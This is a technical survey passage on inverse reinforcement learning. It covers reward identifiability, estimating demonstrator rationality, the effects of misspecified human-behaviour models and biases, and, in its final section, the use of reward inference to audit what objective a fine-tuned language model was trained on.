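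A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies demonstrators with a fixed number of steps and a reward that does not change over time. With one step left, the demonstrator's choice reflects only the immediate reward, and earlier choices then reveal how much the demonstrator values each state. In the two-state world, a person in A with one step left is indifferent under the original reward and almost certain to move under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues extend this result by showing that, in a deterministic environment, the method works if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state, and the deadline is long enough. The method fails if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, because adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from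 those in the other then leaves behaviour unchanged.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis apply the idea to mazes in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The demonstrator walks to the nearest of three goals, so repeated demonstrations in one maze never reveal the other two. Their method chooses the maze where its current estimate of the reward is expected to do worst. In their illustration, three mazes were enough to find all three goals and most of the lava.

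Villin and colleagues measured how well rewards inferred from 100 demonstrations transfer to 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.182 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, and 0.032 when they came from ten that differed from one another to a similar degree. When some of the ten were nearly redundant, choosing the most informative environment at each step reduced the loss from 0.196 to 0.126. In a test with random mazes, their method often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. In those mazes the demonstrator wandered at random, from which the learner could infer that all the reachable squares were equally good.

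A learner can find a unique reward that is still wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers demonstrators with different, unknown discount factors. In a small test problem with two demonstrators, the learner found a reward for every pair of discount factors it tried, and each reward fitted both policies exactly and was unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. A wrong β has a milder effect because it only rescales the reward.

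Observing the demonstrator in more environments cannot rule out that rescaling, because the product of β and the reward determines behaviour in each of them. Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows β. A learner that doesn't know β needs some other source of information to fix the scale.

### Estimating β

The most direct way to estimate β is to watch people pursue a reward the learner already knows. If one option is worth 1 more than another and a person picks it 88% of the time, their β is about 2. Twenty such choices would give only a rough estimate, with a range of about 1.4 to 3 at one standard error either side.

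Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β in this way on small grids. For each simulated person, they collected five responses under each of four known rewards, fitted β, and inferred a new reward from five more responses. The results were close to those obtained with the true β and, when the simulated people were very noisy, much better than those obtained by assuming β = 1. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned reward as consistently as their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that assigning someone a reward for calibration may be difficult outside the laboratory.

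Alternatively, the learner can infer β and the reward together, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did with a gamma prior on β. The data determine only the product of β and the reward, so how it is divided between them depends on the prior. If the prior gives equal probability to a gap of 2 with β = 1 and a gap of 0.5 with β = 4, the posterior will still give them equal probability after a million choices. The estimate of β is informative only if something else fixes the scale of the reward, such as requiring the weights to have unit length.

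Demonstrating a task is often harder than saying which of two trajectories is better, so Ghosal and colleagues fit a separate β for each type of feedback. The ratio between these values is identifiable even when the reward is unknown, although their common scale is not. If a person picks the better of two options 88% of the time when answering questions and 62% of the time when demonstrating, the products of β and the reward difference are 2 and 0.5, so β is four times as large for questions.

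In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high, and less informative when it was low. A very noisy demonstrator chooses almost at random among many trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative ones.

Their user study had seven participants, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The learner fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. The fitted β improved the results for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. However, the experimenters had deliberately made demonstrating difficult by using controls that slipped, so the study does not show how large the difference usually is.

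Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating β when in doubt. They base this partly on a proposition that, if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. The proposition is false, and its proof compares only the numerators, leaving out the partition function. Suppose X is worth 1 and Y 0.9, and the learner assumes β = 1. An optimal demonstrator chooses X, which has a probability of 52% in the learner's model under the true reward, but 73% under a reward that sets Y to 0.

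Another of their propositions supports the advice better. When the demonstrator makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With a gap of 1, the probability of a mistake is 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that assumes too high a β will therefore favour a reward under which the mistake was the correct choice. The example with unit-length weights fits the advice, but the one with bounded rewards does not, because the damage there came from assuming too low a β.

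### A separate β for each feature

People may also be more consistent about some aspects of a task than others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own βᵢ, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is the trajectory's total for feature i and θᵢ its weight. The demonstrations now determine only the products βᵢθᵢ, so even the relative weights are not identifiable. If a feature seems to have no influence, the person may not care about it (θᵢ = 0) or may not have paid attention to it (βᵢ = 0), which is a small example of the difficulty of learning preferences and biases together.

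Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and compares their variance with the variance produced by simulated demonstrators who did or did not optimise them. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about in the task. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns the reward, it assigns that feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones.

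The test used a simulated robot arm that carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrators ignored one or two of four features in ten initial demonstrations, then gave at most five more. Whichever single feature they ignored, the method learned a better reward than one that asked about random features. When they ignored two, the size of the advantage depended on the pair.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. Merker and colleagues measured the change in the true reward of the trajectories the robot preferred, on a scale from the worst available trajectory to the best. Naming the feature raised this score by 0.021 on average, while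 asking without guidance lowered it by 0.018 and showing the behaviour by 0.016.

Most of the improvement came from the different β values. When the learner treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even in the condition where the robot named the feature. When it used the separate β values in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature changed what people demonstrated, but its main benefit was to justify giving that feature a high β.

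The study did not test whether the robot could distinguish indifference from inattention in real people. The experimenters told participants to care about all four features, which ruled out indifference, and the robot always named the correct feature.

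## What happens when the demonstrator is not softmax-optimal?

The softmax model allows for random mistakes, which are less likely the more reward they lose, but it doesn't account for a mistake that a person makes again and again. A learner that uses this model will favour a reward under which the repeated mistake was the right choice.

Suppose someone prefers X to Y but, out of habit, picks Y 60 times in 100. The learner assumes β = 1 and starts with equal probability on two rewards. "Prefers X" gives 1 to X and 0 to Y, and "prefers Y" does the reverse. Each choice of Y multiplies the odds for "prefers Y" by e, and each choice of X divides them by e. After all 100 choices, the odds are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1, in favour of the wrong reward.

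Computing the partition function correctly does not help, because Z is 3.718 under both rewards and cancels. Allowing a wider range of rewards doesn't help either. If the learner allows any gap between the two values, its estimate settles at 0.41 in favour of Y, which predicts exactly 60 choices of Y in 100. Because the fit is perfect, the learner cannot detect the error from the data, and more data only makes it more certain.

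If the habit had led the person to pick Y only 40 times, the learner would have inferred the right preference but underestimated its strength. An error reverses the inferred preference only if it changes which option the person picks most often.

### Which departures does each model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this point. They consider a learner that has unlimited data and so knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The learner finds a reward that would produce this policy under its assumed behaviour model, but the demonstrator follows a different model. The assumed model is robust to this mismatch if, for every possible true reward, the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in the demonstration environment or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies there in the same order.

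| Assumed model | Demonstrators for whom the learner finds the right optimal policies | Demonstrators for whom it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over Q* | Anyone who gives every action some probability and whose most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Only softmax demonstrators with a different β |
| Softmax over soft values | No simple description known | Only soft-value demonstrators with a different β |
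| Perfect optimality | None except those who fit the model | None |

Finding the right optimal policies under the Q* model requires little of the demonstrator, who needs to pick the better of two actions only 51% of the time. Ranking all policies correctly is much harder, because the mistakes must then occur in the proportions that the softmax predicts. Suppose a person likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but picks tea 60% of the time, water 30% and coffee 10%. The learner will correctly serve them tea, but if the tea runs out, it will serve water instead of coffee.

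A learner that assumes one of the two softmax models can infer the wrong reward from a demonstrator that follows the other. Suppose going left leads to a single option worth 1, while going right leads to three options worth 0.5 each, so going left is optimal. With β = 1 and no discounting, however, the soft value of going right is log(3 × exp(0.5)) = 1.60, compared with 1 for going left, so a soft-value demonstrator goes right 65% of the time. A learner that assumes a softmax over Q* will conclude that the options on the right are better.

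### A slightly wrong discount factor

The learner also has to assume a discount factor and transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate show that small errors in either can be serious. They measure the difference between two rewards with a distance called STARC, which ignores scale and shaping. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, none of the three standard models guarantees an error smaller than 0.5, except in a world where actions have no effect on the next state. The same limit applies if the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong.

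The proof relies on shaping, which we can illustrate with the two-state world from the previous section. The original reward was 1 for each step spent staying in B, and γ was 0.9. If we shape it with a potential of 1,000 in B, the agent receives 900 for moving from A to B and −99 for each step it then stays there. At γ = 0.9, moving to B and staying is worth 900 − 891 = 9, the same as under the original reward, so people with these two rewards behave identically. At γ = 0.91, the later losses count for more, so the move is worth 900 − 1,001 = −101. A person with the shaped reward should then stay in A, while a person with the original reward should still go to B.

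A learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0.91 sees the same behaviour from both people, so it infers the same reward for both. Their true rewards are far apart when compared at γ = 0.91, so a single answer cannot be close to both. If the distance between them is 1, the answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them, which explains the limit in the theorem. Comparing rewards at γ = 0.9 would make the two true rewards equivalent, but the learner's answer would then be ambiguous, because the learner can add any shaping at γ = 0.91 without changing its fit.

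Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem when an action is a gamble. A gamble that yields 1,002 or −1,000 with equal probability is worth 1 on average. If the chance of losing is really 51%, it is worth about −19.

These examples need very large rewards that almost cancel. With the previous section's potential of 20, moving to B is worth 7.9 at γ = 0.91, so both people should still move there. A prior that makes nearly cancelling rewards improbable therefore reduces the danger, although the theorems cover every possible reward. Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the possible rewards in an appendix and report that most of their analysis still holds.

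Skalse and Abate also consider demonstrators whose policies differ only slightly from the model's predictions. A model is robust to all such differences if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous behaviour model has this property, because weak preferences barely affect behaviour. With β = 1, someone who values X at 0.01 more than Y picks X 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. The rewards are exact opposites, but an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for rewards close to zero. With a gap of 1 instead of 0.01, the behaviour would have to be off by 23 percentage points before the learner inferred the opposite preference.

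### Does a better behaviour model give a better reward?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether the inferred reward improves steadily as the behaviour model improves. It uses the reward that makes the data most probable instead of a full posterior, but the likelihood is the same.

They first prove a negative result for continuous actions. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who is as close to the model as we like in every state, and whose most probable actions are the ones in the data, but for whom the squared error in the learner's inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

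The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only very close to the recorded actions. In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. If the reward parameter is below 0.001, the demonstrator is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is narrow enough, overall behaviour hardly changes. Yet the recorded action is now overwhelming evidence for a parameter below 0.001, and the learner's model doesn't account for this. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because a real person's quirks would have to coincide with the exact actions in the data.

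The positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model's policy at the true reward, so the error goes to zero as the model's policy approaches the demonstrator's.

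The bound can still be too loose to rule out a reversed preference. The person with the habit satisfies the assumption if the habit adds the same amount, 1.405, to the log odds of Y whatever the gap in value, and if the gap lies between −1 and 1. The KL divergence is 0.24 and c is 0.076, so the theorem bounds the squared error at 6.3. Any two gaps in this range have a squared difference of at most 4, so the bound rules nothing out. The actual squared error is about 2, because the learner infers a gap of 0.41 in favour of Y when the true gap is 1 in favour of X.

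Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor:

2|A|R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ̃ the learner's discount factor and γ* the demonstrator's. With four actions, R_max = 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9. A divergence that large would mean that the demonstrator's actions were typically about 7,000 times as probable as the model predicted.

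This bound shrinks as the error in γ shrinks, whereas Skalse and Abate found that no error in γ is small enough to be safe. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, which rules out the shaping behind Skalse and Abate's result. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. Villin and colleagues state that a misspecified demonstrator adds an error to their guarantees proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

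In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to infer only one number. In three grids, this was the reward for reaching a goal. The grids also contained lava and a waypoint worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the unknown number was the position of the landing pad. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small differences between the model and the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

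Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. The learner modelled the demonstrator as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell. This is encouraging, but the error should vanish anyway once the model matches the demonstrator's own policy. The experiment tests only one path from a wrong model to the right one, and other model errors of the same size might distort the inferred reward more.

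### Biases that make behaviour more informative

A demonstrator's bias can even help a learner that knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of imperfect demonstrator, most of them by changing one part of the Bellman equation. An optimist, for example, overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a myopic planner looks only a few steps ahead. They used 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards, and computed the posterior exactly.

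When the learner knew the bias and its strength, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting at which 30 steps of behaviour revealed more about the reward than 30 steps from a perfectly rational demonstrator. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Optimism gave the best result, followed by a setting of the "illusion of control" model at which, despite the name, demonstrators underestimate their control over events. Chan and colleagues used the same data to pick the best setting for each bias and to test it, which exaggerates the advantage somewhat.

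A driving simulation shows why a bias can help. A car had to merge into traffic, and the learner considered four rewards. The demonstrator planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical posterior probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

*The log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward, and the last column converts it back into a probability.*

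The far-sighted driver merged between two cars under all four rewards, so the learner kept its prior of 25%. The short-sighted drivers overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise, so the learner could tell some of the rewards apart. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a softmax policy identifies it completely. This extends the earlier point that mistakes reveal the strength of a preference.

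When the learner instead treated every demonstrator as a softmax chooser with β = 10, its posterior was often worse than the prior. In the extreme case of the person with the habit, with two rewards, the log loss rose from 0.69 under the prior to 20 under the posterior after 100 choices.

In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a short-sighted demonstrator went to a nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond its planning horizon. The softmax learner inferred that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one. A learner that modelled the demonstrator as short-sighted usually did much better, even if it assumed the wrong horizon or the wrong kind of short-sightedness. But all the demonstrators were simulated, so the study doesn't show which biases a learner should model in people.

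### Can a learner discover the biases by itself?

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, but this improved very little on assuming a softmax. Chan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues blamed their neural network, which was more brittle than an exact planner. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge.

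Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no algorithm can do without such knowledge. They describe a demonstrator by a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Behaviour reveals only the two in combination. The visitor who walked to the library, for example, fits all of these pairs:

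| Planner | Reward | What a robot that served this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | The library is good | Help the visitor reach the library |
| Chooses as badly as possible | The library is bad | Keep the visitor away from the library |
| Takes the observed steps whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Looks only one step ahead | Each observed step is good in itself | Lead the visitor through the same steps, even if the library is closed |

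Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs in the last three rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and show that these pairs are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. Given a program for any planner and reward that fit, a short addition that runs the planner on the reward makes it a program for the behaviour. Adding one more instruction turns that program into a planner that ignores its reward. Pairing this planner with zero reward therefore gives a pair that is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

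The true pair may be much longer, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes, which isn't needed to predict the behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the same argument applies to a program that predicts their behaviour in all of them.

The fixed number of bits depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in optimal planner, the sensible pair might be shorter than the pair with zero reward. But the pair whose planner chooses as badly as possible differs from the sensible pair by little more than a minus sign in the planner and another in the reward. It would be hard to design a language that made one of these two pairs simple and the other complicated without assuming in advance which was correct.

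Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about how rewards relate to behaviour, which it cannot get from observation alone. One such assumption is the softmax with a positive β, which rules out planners that choose badly on purpose or ignore the reward. It does not rule out a demonstrator who likes each step for its own sake, since shaping can produce such a reward.

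Another reply is to use other kinds of evidence, such as what people say. This only works if the behaviour model also allows for the right kind of mistake. Suppose the person with the habit says that they meant to take X, and the learner believes that such statements are true nine times out of ten. The odds for "prefers Y" fall from 485 million to 54 million. If the learner had instead started with a 1% probability that a habit makes the person pick Y 60% of the time whatever they want, the 100 choices would favour "prefers Y" by only 2.8 to 1, and the statement would change this to 3.3 to 1 for "prefers X". But someone has to think of that kind of mistake beforehand to include it in the model.

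The learner can also study the planner separately by watching people pursue a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. This avoids the impossibility result, but behaviour cannot confirm that people plan the same way for their own rewards, because the learner never observes those rewards.

### Richer models of the demonstrator

*Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds particular human failings into the model, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, under which people can change their minds as they approach a reward. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k = 1, the café is worth 0.6 and the library, two steps further on, is worth 1. Four steps before the café, the discounted values are 0.6/5 = 0.12 for the café and 1/7 = 0.14 for the library,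 so the person plans to go to the library. One step before the café, they are 0.30 and 0.25, so the person stops for coffee.

With exponential discounting, the ratio of the two values is the same at every distance. A softmax learner must therefore treat either the plan or the stop for coffee as a slip, and if the person stops every day, it will conclude that they prefer coffee. A learner with the hyperbolic model can attribute the stop to temptation. However, each failing added to the model provides another explanation for the same behaviour. A visit to the café could mean that the person likes coffee, gave in to temptation, or thought the library was closed. This widens the posterior, and the learner needs more varied observations to narrow it.

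Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, allow for consistent mistakes without listing them. They apply the softmax to whole policies instead of separate choices, so a person draws one policy and keeps it. Suppose a policy is a probability q of picking Y, with a density proportional to exp(q) if the person prefers Y and exp(1 − q) if they prefer X. The 60 choices of Y and 40 of X then favour "prefers Y" by only 1.2 to 1. The learner can infer that q is about 0.6, but that value is almost as probable under one preference as under the other. This keeps the learner from mistaking habits for preferences, but it also means that the learner finds out little about people without such habits. With these densities, even a person who always picked Y could not raise the odds above 2.72 to 1.

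*Rational Inverse Reasoning* separates the choice of a plan from its execution. For example, a person who carries a cup to the table chooses a plan, such as which object to pick up first, and then a particular motion. The likelihood is the sum, over all plans that fit a proposed goal, of the plan's probability times the probability of the motion given the plan. The motion follows a softmax with its own rationality coefficient and partition function.

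Using separate values of β for plans and movements matters when people plan well but move clumsily. Suppose the chosen plan is worth 2 more than the alternative under one hypothesis and 2 less under another. If clumsy movements lead the learner to use β = 0.5 for everything, the choice of plan favours the first hypothesis by 2.7 to 1. With β = 3 for plans, the ratio is about 400 to 1. In tests that included a real robot arm, the full system succeeded more often than methods without this kind of inference, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. These figures do not isolate the contribution of the two-level softmax. Both levels still treat errors as random, so a bad habit in planning would mislead this learner too.

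### A low β as a warning

A learner can also try to detect that its model fits badly, instead of modelling the error. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β together with the reward. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, but the robot considers only rewards that depend on the arm's height. None of these rewards explains the push, so the best fit has a low β. The robot then learns little from the push and can treat the low β as a sign that its set of rewards is incomplete.

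Inferring β also helps when the person has a habit, but the benefit disappears with enough data. After 60 choices of Y and 40 of X, the best fit under "prefers Y" has β = 0.41, and the best fit under "prefers X" has β = 0. The first makes the data only 7.5 times as probable as the second, compared with 485 million times when β was fixed at 1. But after 1,000 choices in the same proportions, the ratio is back above 500 million. The estimate of β stays low, but the learner cannot tell from a low β whether the person is careless, has a habit, or cares about something the learner has left out.

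*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on the method described in the previous section, which detects features that a person neglected while teaching. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to and replaces what it learned about the neglected ones with a flat prior. It assumes weights near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant to the task. It then shows the person pairs of trajectories that differ in the neglected features and asks which they prefer.

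In simulations with a robot arm, this prior improved on the usual one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the prior and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned reward significantly. When the robot tells people what to focus on, it sets β to zero for every other feature, which assumes that people can ignore those features on request. If the robot asks someone to consider only the distance to a person, but they prefer a trajectory partly because the cup stays upright, the robot will attribute the whole preference to distance.

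### Keeping every reward that remains possible

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the behaviour model with a declared limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of optimal. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which each demonstrator k has an average reward at most εₖ below the best possible. The rewards of all state-action pairs are non-negative and sum to one, which fixes the scale.

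In the habit example, let X be worth x and Y be worth 1 − x. If the person prefers X, picking Y 60% of the time loses them 0.6 × (2x − 1) on average. If they prefer Y, picking X the other 40% of the time loses them 0.4 × (1 − 2x). With a declared limit of 0.3 on this loss, x can be anything from 0.125 to 0.75, so both preferences remain possible. Adding a more careful demonstrator, who picks X 90% of the time and has a limit of 0.1, narrows the range to between 0.44 and 0.75. The learner does not count how often a choice occurs as evidence for a preference, so the habit cannot make it certain of the wrong reward.

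The paper proves that the set of rewards can only shrink as demonstrators are added, and that it always contains the true reward if every declared limit is correct. The guarantees do not require an optimal demonstrator. If some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their limits are small, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. Another guarantee applies when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that their limits together rule out every reward under which the optimal policy would do badly. The paper also constructs cases in which a maximum-entropy learner with β chosen using the declared limits keeps a fixed error, while the error of the set-based method can be made arbitrarily small.

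The method depends on someone knowing the limits. Suppose the true value of x is 0.7 and someone declares a limit of 0.1 for the person with the habit, who really loses 0.24. The remaining range is 0.44 to 0.58, which excludes the true value, but the learner has no reason to suspect a mistake because the range is not empty. Limits that are too generous leave almost every reward possible, and a useful limit may have to be tight. Under one of the paper's conditions, if earlier demonstrators covered 20 state-action pairs and a new one spends 10% of their time elsewhere, a limit below 0.005 guarantees that the new demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards.

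A constant reward also satisfies every limit, so the learner needs a further rule to choose a useful reward from the set. The rewards in the set have no probabilities attached, so the learner cannot compute the posterior mean that earlier sections used for decisions unless it adds a prior over them.

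## Can the same inference recover what a language model is optimising?

Developers usually train a language model to imitate text, then train it further to earn a high reward. An auditor who does not know that reward could try to infer it from the model's output, treating the trained model as the demonstrator.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text. An auditor can also treat the prompt as the state and the whole completion as a single action. This makes planning unnecessary, but Z then has a term for every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there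 are 10¹⁰⁰ completions of 20 tokens.

### A softmax over two texts

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) avoid this sum by comparing two completions at a time. They train a baseline model with reinforcement learning to produce an aligned model that writes less toxic text. Both models then continue the same prompts, and the learner treats the aligned model's text, o⁺, as preferred to the baseline's, o⁻.

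The reward is linear, R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Each weight in θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and the same variance. The likelihood of one pair is

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = exp(αR(o⁺)) / [exp(αR(o⁺)) + exp(αR(o⁻))],

where α is a fixed rationality coefficient. This is the softmax over two options, also known as the Bradley-Terry model, and its partition function has only two terms. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by variational inference, with a normal distribution that treats the weights as independent.

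They tested six models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and later one with 8 billion. The prompts came from the public data set RealToxicityPrompts, and each continuation was about 20 tokens long. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, the baseline models wrote toxic text 12% to 26% of the time, while most of the aligned models did so no more than 2% of the time. The inferred reward scored the aligned model's text higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and in 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When the true reward was helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both.

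### A comparison that nobody made

The visitor in the corridor actually had the option of turning left, but the aligned model never chose between its own text and the baseline's. The analyst constructed that choice set, and a wrong choice set can mislead a learner, as we saw earlier.

The method can still recover the training reward, but for a different reason. Training penalises the aligned model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the best policy under such a penalty as

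π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the completion and Z(x) a sum over all completions. Here β is the strength of the penalty, so it divides the reward instead of multiplying it.

Suppose clean text has reward 1 and toxic text 0, the penalty strength is 0.5, and the reference model writes toxic text 20% of the time. The aligned model then writes toxic text 3.3% of the time. If the analyst pairs each aligned text with a baseline text from the reference model, the aligned text is clean and the baseline text toxic in 19.3% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 2.6%. The ratio of these two frequencies is e², so with α = 1 the learner infers a reward gap of 2, which is the true gap divided by 0.5. In general, the learner is inferring which model wrote which text, and the best guess depends on the ratio π/π_ref, whose logarithm is r/β plus a constant for each prompt.

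This argument requires training to have reached its optimum and the baseline to be the reference model. Suppose training ignored politeness, and both the reference and aligned models are polite half the time. An analyst who chose a baseline that is polite 10% of the time would infer a reward gap of log 9, or 2.20, in favour of politeness. Any accidental side effect of training would also look like something the reward favoured.

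High accuracy at telling the models apart therefore doesn't show that a learner has recovered the reward. In the toxicity example, both texts are clean in most pairs, so even a learner that knew the true reward could identify the aligned model's text only 58% of the time. A learner that did better would be using some other difference between the models. The real classifier gives graded scores, so knowing the reward could allow higher accuracy there, but we can't tell from the 75% figure alone whether the learner recovered the reward or used another difference.

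*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, shows a further risk in constructing the pairs. Its method looks for a single reward that separates the two models' texts by a wide margin. In a small demonstration, the team paired non-toxic outputs from the aligned model with toxic outputs from the earlier one. This selection puts the toxicity labels into the data, so the learner would find a penalty on toxicity whatever the aligned model's training had rewarded. In the main experiments, the inferred rewards classified toxic text slightly more accurately than the reward used in training. That is useful for a toxicity filter, but it also means the inferred reward differs from the one the audit was meant to recover.

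### Why the posterior had to shrink

Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant fell in every round, which they present as evidence that the reward was becoming less ambiguous. They say a rise would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward.

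With this likelihood, however, the width cannot rise. When the variational fit reaches its optimum, the variance of each weight satisfies

1/σ²(new) = 1/σ²(old) + α² Σ p(1 − p)(Δφ)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs, Δφ is the difference between the two texts in the relevant feature, p is the predicted probability of the observed preference, and p(1 − p) is averaged over the fitted posterior. No term in the sum is negative, so the variance cannot grow whatever the data contain. The width could rise only if the optimiser stopped too early.

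The posterior can even narrow more slowly when the reward explains the data better. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the reward scores two texts equally and 0.0475 when it predicts the preference with 95% probability. Labels assigned by coin flips would therefore usually narrow the posterior faster than consistent labels on the same texts.

The width of the posterior also does not show the direction of the preference. If the analyst swapped all the labels, so that the baseline's texts counted as preferred, the posterior would be the exact mirror image of the original, just as narrow but favouring a reward for toxicity.

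Bou and colleagues also compared the five-round procedure with a single round. The log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 after one, while pairwise accuracy was almost the same (75.2% and 76.0%). If the features have the model's full 2,048 dimensions, a typical weight's standard deviation was about 16% smaller after five rounds. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both procedures used the same data, the difference must come from the approximation or from the five-round procedure's extra optimisation steps.

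The log-determinant is also a poor way to compare models of different sizes. It was −1,285 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a more identifiable reward. But that model has 4,096 dimensions. If the learner used all of them, the typical standard deviation was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the smaller model, so each weight was less certain.

### Unfamiliar texts, irrelevant words and retraining

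The inferred reward should be more uncertain for texts unlike those in the training data. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a text's distance from the training data, with distance adjusted for how widely each feature varies. The model's form makes a high correlation likely, because the variance of a linear reward is Σσ²φ², which grows as the features move away from their average of zero. The variance is useful for identifying unfamiliar texts, but not familiar texts with the wrong score.

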